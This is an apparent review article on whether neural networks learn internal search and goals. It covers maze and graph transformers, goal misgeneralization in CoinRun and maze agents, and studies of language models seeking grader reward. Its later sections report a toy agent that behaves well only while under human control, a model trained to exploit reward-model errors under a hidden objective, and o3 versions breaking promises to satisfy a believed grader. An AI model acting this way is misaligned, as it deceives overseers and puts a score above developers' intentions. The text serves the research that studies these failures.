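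A network could solve a star graph by following each branch outwards until one reaches the goal. It could also work backwards from the goal, where it never has to choose between edges because only one leads into each node. Success therefore shows that a network looks several steps ahead, but not that it compares alternatives.

### Maps inside maze transformers

A team at the AI Safety Camp, led by Michael Ivanitskiy, trained transformers on mazes to find out what an internal search looks like. The team wrote each maze as text that listed the connected squares in random order, then the start, the goal and the shortest path. The transformers learned to write the path one square at a time. Most of the mazes had no loops, so they had only one route from start to goal.

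The team published its hypotheses in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* before publishing its results. A network that relied on heuristics might memorize solutions to patterns that recur across mazes. One that searched might discard dead ends, extend several paths in parallel, or keep a record of the squares on its future path. The team also expected to find attention heads that pick out neighbouring squares.

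In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) found the neighbour heads and an internal map of the maze. In a network with 9.6 million weights, linear probes could reconstruct most of the walls from the activations at a single token, the marker just before the path begins. The probes worked best at the second layer. During training, the map became clearer at about the same times as the network's performance improved. A smaller network, trained only on mazes without forks, never formed a clear map, but it did have a head that attended mainly to squares one step away along open passages.

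The larger network's mistakes suggest that it didn't always use its map to find a route. The table gives its results on new mazes without loops.

| | 6-by-6 mazes (%) | 7-by-7 mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Path exactly correct | 82.4 | 29.3 |
| Path never crosses a wall | 84.0 | 29.7 |
| Path ends at the goal | 99.2 | 98.4 |

In at least two thirds of the 7-by-7 mazes, the network reached the goal by going through a wall. These mazes were unfamiliar because it had trained on mazes that were dense only within a 6-by-6 area. That could explain why it didn't find a valid path, but the network could just as well have stopped or wandered off. It had apparently learned that paths end at the goal, which is true of every training example and much easier to learn than how to get there. Even on the smaller mazes, it chose correctly at the first fork 86.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% at a randomly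 chosen point on the path.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's internal map of a maze affects the path it draws. They studied two networks with about 19 million weights, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers don't have to specify what the features mean. Some features represented a passage between two particular squares. When the researchers switched on the feature for a passage that the maze didn't have, the network often drew a path as if the passage were there.

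Adding passages worked better than removing them. One of the networks failed on mazes with more passages than it had trained on, because the longer text used positions it had never learned to handle. When the researchers added the extra passage directly to its activations, it responded correctly in 35% of cases, so its internal map could represent mazes that it couldn't process as text.

These experiments show that the map affects the path, but neither study identified how the network gets the path from the map. Neither reported a search algorithm, such as one that follows parallel paths or discards dead ends. A network could use a map in a much simpler way. The network that Fang and Rajan studied seemed to use its map to calculate the direction of the goal.

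### A circuit that climbs from the goal

The full computation from input to answer is better understood in a network trained on trees, which are graphs that branch out from a root without rejoining. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. The network received the shuffled edges, the root and a goal at the end of a branch, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote exactly the right path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

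Suppose the correct path is R → A → B → C → G, where R is the root and G the goal. To choose A as its first move, the network proceeds as follows:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the start of each edge to the token for its end. The token for G in the edge C → G now also contains C. The same layer copies the goal to the final position, where the network makes its prediction.
2. In the second layer, a head at the final position looks for the edge that ends in G and copies its start, C.
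3. The third layer does the same with C and finds B, and the fourth finds A. Since A comes directly after R, the network chooses A.

The first layer prepares the edges and each later layer can climb one level, so a six-layer network can climb five levels this way. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. At the final position, the network then joins the partial paths where they overlap.

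If that still isn't enough, the last two layers use a rule of thumb that favours neighbours with children of their own. Their attention heads attend to all edges except those leaving the current node, and each edge raises the score of its start and lowers the score of its end. For nodes in the middle of the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. A neighbour with children has its score raised by the edges below it but not lowered, because the edge from the current node is excluded. Dead ends elsewhere in the tree only have their scores lowered. This is a sensible guess on a long path, because a neighbour without children can't lead any further.

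The researchers tested the climbing steps by replacing a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height. If the output encodes only that node, the replacement should make no difference. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps. Replacing the contents of the register tokens had no effect on paths of up to four steps, little effect at five and a large effect beyond that, as the explanation predicts. The researchers analysed only edge lists that run from the ends of the branches up to the root, though other orders seemed to produce similar mechanisms.

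This network solves a search problem with very little search. Climbing a tree requires no comparison of routes, since every node has only one parent, and the training data did not require the network to learn a more general method. The network also combines a precise algorithm for nearby goals with a crude heuristic for distant ones, so tests on short paths alone would have missed the heuristic.

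### Why star graphs are hard to learn

Networks often fail to learn to solve star graphs, even though working backwards would solve these too. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design, to write the whole path from the centre to the goal. Each experiment used 200,000 graphs with the same number of branches and the same branch length. The networks learned the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked the right branch about as often as they would by guessing at random, which is one time in five when there are five branches. Even GPT-2 Large, which had already been trained on ordinary text, did no better.

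This happens because next-token training gives the network the correct earlier nodes when it learns to predict each node. In the example above, it learns to write 8 after seeing 4 and 1, which it can do by finding the edge that starts at 1, without looking at the goal. The same shortcut predicts 5 after 8. Only the first move requires looking ahead, and once the network has learned the shortcut, training on the later nodes no longer helps it learn to do that.

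To check that the networks had learned this shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a randomly chosen first node. The networks nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

Learning to predict the first move is hard when the network is trained on that move alone, because training doesn't reward a partly correct method. Suppose finding the move takes five backward steps, and the network could learn any of ten operations for each step. Only one of the 100,000 combinations works, and a combination with four correct steps predicts no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan proved that the training needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, assuming that any single wrong step makes the answer useless. This is another example of the reachability problem, although real networks may find intermediate solutions that this assumption excludes. For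 instance, Xu and colleagues got a small transformer to solve branches of three nodes, but not four.

The same networks could learn the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan changed the prediction target. If the network wrote the path in reverse, starting from the goal, every node became easy to predict, and even networks trained from scratch succeeded. They also tried hiding the correct earlier nodes, so that the network had to predict the entire path from the graph alone. Most networks couldn't fit even the training data under this harder condition, but some learned the easier graphs. In one successful case, the network first became accurate on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests that it had learned to work backward on its own.

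*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) also attributes the failure to excess supervision and describes several training changes that fix it. Predicting further ahead is one way to make the shortcut less useful. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), small networks trained to predict two nodes at a time learned to reason backwards from the goal. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports another failure of ordinary next-token training. With five branches of length five, networks that predicted up to four tokens at once still failed, and only a network that also learned the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy.

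Results from different studies aren't always comparable, because some generate new graphs throughout training while others use a fixed set. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes lower scores for two existing methods to its use of the original, fixed set of 200,000 graphs. Training with rewards instead of correct answers can also fail. According to *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), existing reinforcement-learning methods fail on graphs with ten branches of length ten, where the network never receives a reward to learn from.

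### Mixing easy and hard problems

A network could avoid learning all the steps at once if its training also included problems that need only one or two. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) tested this on graphs whose edges have a direction and never form a loop. Unlike in a tree, several edges can lead into the same node. The network had to output only the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers measured difficulty by look-ahead, roughly the number of steps a network must check before it can distinguish the right path from the wrong ones.

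They trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes, using three kinds of data:

- **Random graphs.** Most of these need a look-ahead of only one or two steps. The trained network was unreliable on harder problems, even at five steps, which it had occasionally met in training.
- **Star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches.** This network did reasonably well on the balanced graphs below, but less well on random ones.
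- **Balanced graphs.** The researchers made every look-ahead from 1 to 20 equally common and removed features that would make heuristics useful. The network was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

The random graphs were extremely varied, but a shallow rule solved most of them. This supports the earlier prediction that the kind of variety matters more than the number of different tasks.

To find out what the successful networks were doing, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and traced which ones affected the answer. They found a procedure called path merging, in which the network stores a set for each node, listing either the nodes it can reach or the nodes that can reach it. If the set for node 1 contains 3, and the set for node 3 contains 5, the next layer can merge the two sets to show that 1 can reach 5. Each layer does this for all nodes at once, so the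 distance covered can double with each layer. When the researchers applied their method to 2,000 graphs, path merging explained almost all of the trained networks' answers. The same method did not find path merging in an untrained network.

This is closer to search than climbing a tree is. Where the current node has several neighbours, the network can work out which of them lead to the goal and choose one of those. It checks only whether a neighbour can reach the goal and does not rank the routes. The method also answers an objection in the post *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, which argued that a network without a loop must use a separate layer for each step of a search. A few layers can cover many steps by merging sets in parallel.

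The successful and unsuccessful experiments differ in several ways. Saparov and colleagues used far more data, let every token attend to every other token, and trained the network to name a single node instead of a whole path. Naming a single node removes the shortcut, but that can't be enough, because Xu and colleagues also trained small networks to name only the first node, and these still failed on longer branches of a fixed length. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixture of difficulties. The network learns to take a single step from problems with a look-ahead of one, and is rewarded for repeating that step on problems with a look-ahead of two. In the example with ten possible operations, learning five steps one at a time means trying about 50 operations instead of 100,000 combinations.

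Mixed difficulty may also explain why the tree network succeeded despite learning to write whole paths. Every move after the first is trivial in a star graph, but a tree may have another fork close to the goal, where choosing correctly takes only one or two backward steps. A single training path can therefore include both easy and hard decisions. Researchers could test this explanation by training the same network on trees that fork only at the root.

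A network can learn a real algorithm in a form that works only slightly beyond its training range. One network trained on balanced graphs with look-aheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. Saparov and colleagues attribute this to the network rarely merging the largest sets available. It had more layers than it needed for 12 steps, so training did not require it to use them efficiently.

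The researchers trained eight-layer networks on 236 million examples, using 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. Making the networks larger didn't help consistently. On graphs of 31 nodes, larger networks reached a partial solution sooner, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to find the complete one. All of these networks were very small, so the trend is weak evidence about models with billions of weights. The researchers suggest that much larger models or a different order of training might do better.

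They also let the networks write out the steps of a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then backs up and tries another. Three layers were then enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs still took more training.

### How many layers does a search need?

When a trained network fails at a task, experiments can't show whether its design makes the task impossible or training failed to find a solution. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, addressed both questions with theorems about depth-first search, all with computer-checked proofs. The network writes the nodes it visits one at a time, including those it revisits when backing out of a dead end. On the star graph above, it might write 4, 9, 2, 7, 2, 9, 4, 1, 8, 5.

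They first proved that on dense graphs with N nodes, a one-layer transformer needs a size of order N² to choose the next node correctly, while a two-layer transformer can do so with about N log N. Size means the number of attention heads times the width of the activations times the number of bits in each value. It limits how much information one layer can bring to a single position. For 100 nodes, N² is 10,000 and N log₂ N is about 664, ignoring constant factors. The theorem doesn't imply that the two-layer network has fewer weights or runs faster.

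One layer struggles because the two ends of an edge are separate tokens. If the network is at node 4 and needs an edge that starts there, the answer is in the token after the 4, but that token doesn't yet contain any record that its edge started at 4. A dense graph with N nodes has on the order of N² edges, and the layer would have to bring information about all of them to the output. With two layers, the first can copy each edge's start to its end, which is also the first step in the tree network. The bound grows with the number of edges, so it is much weaker for sparse graphs such as trees, which have only N − 1. This fits with *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), which constructs a one-layer transformer that finds paths in trees by writing out its steps.

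In the two-layer construction, the second layer has one head for moving forward and one for going back. The forward head raises the score of every node that the current node leads to, then cancels the score of any node already in the written trace. The backward head gives a smaller score to the node the search came from. In the example, after the network returns from 9 to 4, nodes 1 and 6 have the highest scores. Node 7 leads nowhere, so only the previous node, 2, has a substantial score there, and the network goes back to it.

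Additional layers allow the network to look ahead before each move. Ma and Sojoudi proved that k layers, for k of at least 3, can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. With six layers, the first prepares the edges and the second records what each node can reach in one step. The next three layers double that distance to 2, 4 and 8, and the last layer chooses a move. The step to the neighbouring node brings the total to nine. With ten layers, it would be 129.

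This result shows what a network can do with suitable weights, but nobody has shown that training finds them. The construction also lets tokens attend to later tokens, which most language models don't allow, and its width grows with the number of nodes. The construction tests whether the goal is within range of a neighbour but doesn't choose the shortest route. Nine steps is not an upper limit for six layers, because the trained networks of Saparov and colleagues handled look-aheads of up to 20.

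The theorem about training covers only the two-layer network, without the extra look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and the information that each second-layer head writes, leaving gradient descent to learn which tokens those heads should attend to and how strongly. The training data were written-out search traces on one shape of graph, a short chain leading to a hub with several neighbours, with the labels shuffled at random. The starting weights also had to be small and follow a particular pattern.

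Under these conditions, they proved that the trained network's error approaches zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with loops. The preference for moving forward grows twice as fast as the preference for going back, so the network eventually backtracks only when it has no unvisited option. In an experiment with 16-node graphs, the model eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 search states they tested from 300 random graphs.

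A network trained on search traces from one simple graph can therefore generalize the search, but those traces demonstrated the search, including backtracking. The network also records visited nodes in the text it writes rather than in a hidden plan. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of search, in which the network chooses what to explore next and an outside program reveals the result. Transformers trained to imitate several search strategies had some success on trees deeper than those in training. Without special training, the language model Qwen3-8B did no better than choosing at random among the unexplored options.

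*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to showing how search could arise without demonstrations. In its analysis, the network trains on trees of depth one until it succeeds often enough, then on trees of depth two, and learns a depth-first search that also works on deeper trees. This proof relies on simplifying assumptions too, and it freezes most of the trained weights for the second stage. But it shows how training on easy problems first can make a longer search learnable from success alone.

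### Repeating the same layers

A network can also perform more steps by running the same layers repeatedly, as the Sokoban network does. Avi Schwarzschild and co-workers trained recurrent networks on small mazes, then ran them for extra rounds on larger ones. Arpit Bansal and co-workers refined the method by feeding the maze into the network again in every round and training it to make progress from any intermediate state.

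*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse in Looped Transformers* (2026) re-tested one of Bansal's networks, which had trained on 9-by-9 mazes for 30 rounds. On mazes of that size, the prediction at each point in the image settled after 6.2 rounds on average, compared with 19.7 rounds on 33-by-33 mazes. The larger mazes are 3.7 times as wide, and their predictions took 3.2 times as long to settle, which is roughly what we would expect if information spreads outwards at a steady speed. The network solved all 32 of the smaller mazes after 25 rounds, and its solutions were still correct after 120.

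The researchers then froze the activations at each point as soon as its prediction had settled, and the network no longer solved any of the mazes. One explanation is that a point continues to pass on useful information after its prediction is final. But the network also uses neighbouring points to produce each prediction, so the prediction at a frozen point can still change. In the 9-by-9 mazes, the predictions at 2.9% of the frozen points later changed, and one wrong point is enough for a maze to count as unsolved. The test also used only one trained network.

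A network can solve a maze without loops by dead-end filling, which means repeatedly blocking any square with only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the goal. When nothing more can be blocked, only the route remains. This method works on mazes of any size and doesn't involve comparing routes. Brandon Knutson and co-workers varied features of the mazes other than size and found that maze-solving networks often failed when the mazes had loops or the start was no longer at a dead end. They suspected that one of the networks had learned an approximate form of dead-end filling.

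Neither side of a loop is a dead end, so to find the shortest path, a solver has to work out which side is shorter. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) tests this on Maze-Hard, a set of 30-by-30 mazes with loops. Its solver, CRAM, finds an answer by letting a set of values settle to the minimum of a formula called an energy. The version designed for mazes with a single route solved none of the 1,000 test mazes. Adding a hidden layer that could store distances, along with 11 learned parameters, raised this to 99.9% after less than 30 seconds of training. A rival solver, FPRM, solved 86.9%.

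This is strong evidence that distances were what was missing, but weak evidence about what networks would learn from ordinary training. As in MesaNet, the designers built the optimization into the solver, and training only adjusted a few numbers. A general-purpose looped network that developed its own record of distances, and switched routes when researchers edited that record, would be a much better example of learned search.

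Continuous chain of thought applies repetition to language models. As *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) defines it, the model adds its raw output activations directly to its input and runs again. A single "thought" can then hold several possibilities at once, whereas a model normally has to turn its output into a word before continuing, which limits it to one option.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can use such thoughts to determine which of two candidate nodes is reachable from a starting node. On the star graph above, the first thought would contain 4 and its neighbours 9, 1 and 6. The second would add 2, 8 and 3, and the third 7, 5 and 0. The model then checks which candidate is among these nodes. It needs enough thoughts to cover the graph's diameter, which is the longest shortest path between any two nodes, whereas a written depth-first search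 may have to go down several wrong branches first. Like path merging, this procedure explores many routes in parallel without ranking them. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, so researchers have to check a trained model's activations to see whether it explores this way.

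## What goals do the trained networks pursue?

In the maze and graph experiments, the input specified the goal, so researchers knew what it was. An agent that learns only from rewards isn't given a goal, so it has to learn both what to reach and how to reach it, and researchers can understand how it finds routes without knowing its goal. In the Sokoban network, for example, researchers could use probes to read the plans but not a separate score for each plan.

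The training reward often doesn't determine which goal a network learns to pursue. Suppose the programmer chose a reward R, and a different reward R′ has the same value in every situation that comes up in training. Reinforcement learning changes the weights only in response to the rewards received, so training on R and training on R′ would make exactly the same updates. Which of the two the network comes to pursue depends on which is easier for it to learn, and the difference shows only in situations where R and R′ differ.

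### The CoinRun agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a situation in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only way to earn points is to reach a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. They trained a network without memory for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

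In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains capable in a new situation but earns little reward, because it seems to pursue something other than the training reward. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead.

Langosco and colleagues make the distinction exact by comparing two explanations of an agent's route. The first is that the agent is heading for some goal, and the second is that it reacts by a fixed rule to whatever is directly in front of it. They tested the comparison on artificial routes through a grid. A route to the place where the goal used to be had a probability of about e^−14 under the first explanation and e^−30 under the second, so it counts as goal-directed. A route that wandered at random until it met a memorized path had probabilities of e^−72 and e^−69, so it doesn't. The comparison uses only behaviour, so it can't establish that the network represents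 a goal.

Counting coins can also be misleading, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could account for the difference, so the higher rate doesn't show that the standard agent was pursuing the coin.

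The agent's wrong goal could have been to move right or to reach the wall, which are the same thing in an ordinary level. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues used a wall that the agent could walk through. The network has two outputs, a policy that chooses the moves and an estimate of future reward. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to it. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from this estimate would have expected the agent to stop there, but it carried on through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The policy had learned to move right, the estimate had come to depend on the wall, and neither depended much on coins.

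An agent can also learn a wrong goal that matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In another game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and it needed a key for each one. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Collecting keys was a good strategy in training, and the agent probably learned this goal more easily because it encountered keys more often than it received rewards.

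None of this requires an internal optimizer. "Move right and jump over whatever is in the way" is a heuristic, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. The team member who wrote that statement later said that whether it is true depends on the definition, and thought it reasonable to count an agent that reliably solves mazes as an optimizer even if it runs no explicit search. Under the narrower 2019 definition, the experiments show how an internal objective could come to differ from the training objective, but the networks tested may not have an internal objective.

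### Controlling which goal training produces

The simplest remedy is to include training levels where the two goals require different behavior. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. The original 100,000 levels varied widely, but only in their obstacles, and no amount of that kind of variety would have separated the coin from the end of the level.

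The new positions don't have to cover the whole level. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top-right corner, and then enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large, possibly because the corner is still a good guide when the cheese is always near it, whereas an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of a level loses the whole reward.

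*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) tracks how an agent's goal changed during training. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase. Each phase brought a more complex policy and moved the agent closer to the best possible reward. If the cheese had always been in the corner, heading there would have earned full reward, so training would not have pushed the agent beyond that policy.

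Another approach keeps the training levels unchanged but also lets the agent see the new ones. In *CoinRun*, the ACE agent continued to learn on levels with the coin in other places, without any reward information from those levels. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level, ACE went back for the coin. This approach is useful if developers can collect examples of the new situation before it matters, but they often can't.

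### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goal inside one of Langosco's maze networks. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory, and was trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 area. They tested it on 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside that area and the agent had to choose at some square between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner.

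The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it hadn't simply learned the wrong goal. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese, and the path distance from the choice point to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even among mazes with equally long paths. That would be odd for an agent comparing route lengths, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. It suggests that nearby cheese triggers the network to pursue it.

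The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them are active where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from a different maze. This changed the most likely move at the choice point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

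Mini and colleagues next set a single activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value at a place of their choice. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked there. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes without any cheese, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.65 means a chance of only 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%, of making every move correctly the first time. Squares far from the route to the corner were the hardest to steer the agent towards. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in some way they didn't find.

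This is good evidence that the location of the target is partly separate from the machinery for reaching it, because the rest of the network can use a position that researchers have written in. But the edit changes only where the network registers cheese, not its tendency to move toward cheese.

Mini and colleagues tested the strength of the attraction more directly by recording the network's activations with and without cheese and subtracting the difference from the running network. The agent then pursued cheese much less, often behaving as if the network had not detected it, but adding the difference didn't make the agent pursue cheese more. When they made a similar edit for the corner, adding the difference drew the agent there, but subtracting it did nothing. If the network had one adjustable weight for each goal, both edits should have worked in both directions. The evidence fits better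 with several overlapping mechanisms that respond to different features of the maze.

### A hand-built optimizer with a learned goal

Neither the CoinRun agent nor the cheese network is known to search. In 2022 one experimenter programmed a search directly into an agent, so that training determined only the goal. The agent moves on a grid, starting at (0, 0). Its training loss is lower the higher it climbs and the closer it stays to the line y = x. Training episodes end when it reaches y = 5, and from y = 6 onwards it counts as free from human control.

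A simple agent that looked one step ahead stayed fairly close to the diagonal even after humans could no longer control it. The other agent used a tree search to look up to 12 steps ahead and had a perfect model of its world, including when humans could still control it and how gradient descent would change its weights. This agent kept to the diagonal while under control and left the diagonal afterward.

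The experimenter wrote almost everything that made this possible by hand. Training supplied only the agent's estimate of its loss, which was accurate near the diagonal below y = 5, where all the data came from, and badly wrong elsewhere. The original program also had a bug that let the agent change this estimate during planning to make its existing behaviour look better. The experimenter fixed the bug and ran the program 20 times from different random starting points. The agent stayed almost fully on course in 5 runs and mostly on course in 6. In 2 runs it behaved well only while under control, and in the other 7 it either went clearly wrong or never climbed very high.

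The dramatic result appeared in 2 of 20 runs, in a system built to make it possible. The experiment illustrates that a search will exploit errors in its objective wherever it can reach them, and that those errors are likely to be largest where there was no training data. It provides little evidence about whether training would produce the search or the knowledge of when control ends.

### Goals learned by predicting other agents

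A network can also represent another agent's goals. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict what goal-directed agents would do next. The agents had to visit coloured places in a particular order, avoiding walls and ignoring other colours. In one version they moved on a grid, and in the other they were simulated four-legged robots, which the network had to control joint by joint. The training data contained only what each agent observed and did, with no rewards or record of where it was trying to go.

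Knowing which colour the agent is heading for helps predict its next move. Linear probes could decode this colour from the grid network's activations, and their confidence in the right answer grew as the agent's moves gave more evidence of its destination. The probes' accuracy rose up to the fourth of the network's six layers and stayed high from there to the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network and trained a small controller for each destination g, which changes the activations e in one layer:

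e ← e + U_g e

U_g, a matrix with few free parameters, is the only part that differs between destinations. With a controller switched on, the network acts as an agent going to g instead of predicting where some agent might be going. When the researchers switched controllers in the right order, the network had a high success rate on sequences of destinations that were longer than those in training and in new orders. This worked best when they inserted the controller near the middle of the network. Probes could still read the destination from the later layers, but by then the network was apparently already turning it into a particular move.

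The goal is more separable in this network than in the cheese network, because one small edit selects a whole stretch of behaviour, which the same frozen network carries out. But the researchers used the true destinations to train these controllers, so the experiment doesn't show that the network would settle on a goal by itself. They later trained a second network without those labels to discover the controllers and when to switch between them. Reinforcement learning that chose among controllers instead of single moves then solved tasks with rare rewards that ordinary fine-tuning failed to solve.

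These networks infer goals from behaviour and can act on any of those goals once one is selected. This makes it more plausible that a network could reuse what it learns from predicting people, as Hubinger and colleagues had suggested. It is unknown whether the networks compare routes, since a controller could instead activate a good set of navigation habits.

### Language models that side with the grader

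Language models train on text that describes tests, graders and reinforcement learning, so they could acquire a high score itself as a goal. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from the older problem of reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers didn't intend. In a well-known example, a game-playing boat learned to spin in circles without having any concept of reward. A reward-seeking model works out what will score well and acts on it. It may consider faking test results, conclude that a grader would notice, and do the work properly, exactly as the developers wanted.

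Reward-seeking is harder to remove than the CoinRun agent's habit of running right. Placing the coins randomly during training removed that habit because running right then lost reward. A model that correctly predicts its grader never loses reward for doing so, however many new environments the developers add. If the grader makes a mistake, training favours a model that follows the grader over one that follows the developers' intentions.

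In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-workers at Anthropic built a model organism with a goal of this kind. They trained a language model on invented documents about errors made by reward models, the networks that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited other errors that it had encountered only in the documents. Four teams then examined it without knowing what it had learned, and three discovered the hidden objective.

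Readers disagreed about whether this model is an internal optimizer. One argued that every large language model since GPT-3 is one, because they all learn from examples in their input. Another agreed only in a weak sense, and thought the model did about as much optimizing as one that follows strange, detailed instructions, except that it had memorized them. A third saw it as an explicit optimizer of reward, which surprised them because training had only reinforced particular behaviours. The memorized-instructions view seems closest to the evidence. Exploiting errors that training never rewarded requires something more general than a set of separate habits, but a rule such as "add whatever reward models like" would be enough. A model can follow that rule without generating several answers and comparing their likely scores.

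Marks and co-workers put the objective in deliberately. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces a similar objective. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. If the two copies behave differently, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may suspect a test.

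They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
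|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

When the late version believed that the grader rewards finishing, it broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. The early version broke its promise much less often than before, whichever belief it held, perhaps because all the documents draw attention to honesty. The difference between the two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

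Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. In 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of users or developers, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents gave two other authorities conflicting preferences, the model's preference between them changed little during training. This control rules out the possibility that later versions simply absorb any document more readily. In a separate experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after it was trained to cheat on tests.

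The measurements show that beliefs about the grader causally influence behaviour, a stronger result than finding the word "grader" in a chain of thought. They don't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Either motive would produce the same measurements, but a model that wanted approval only as a means to avoid such changes would have no reason to please a grader that could no longer affect it.

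### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Varied training helped the CoinRun agent learn the right goal, but it may have the opposite effect here. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as seeking reward.

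Suppose that each time a strategy earns reward, training makes it 1.1 times as likely relative to the alternatives, and that there are 200 such updates. A useful habit starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. With one environment, both grow by the same factor, so the habit stays 1,000 times as common. With ten environments that each need a different habit, each habit gets only 20 updates and grows about 7-fold. Reward-seeking earns reward in all ten, so it gets all 200 updates and grows about 190 million-fold. In the 2019 model, the same division by the number of situations made an internal optimizer worthwhile. *Physics of RL* derives a scaling law from a similar toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate however rare it is at the start.

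The argument assumes that reinforcing reward-seeking in one environment strengthens it in the others, and that reward-seeking earns as much reward as the specialized habits do. If working out what the grader rewards takes extra computation or often gives the wrong answer, training could favor the habits instead.

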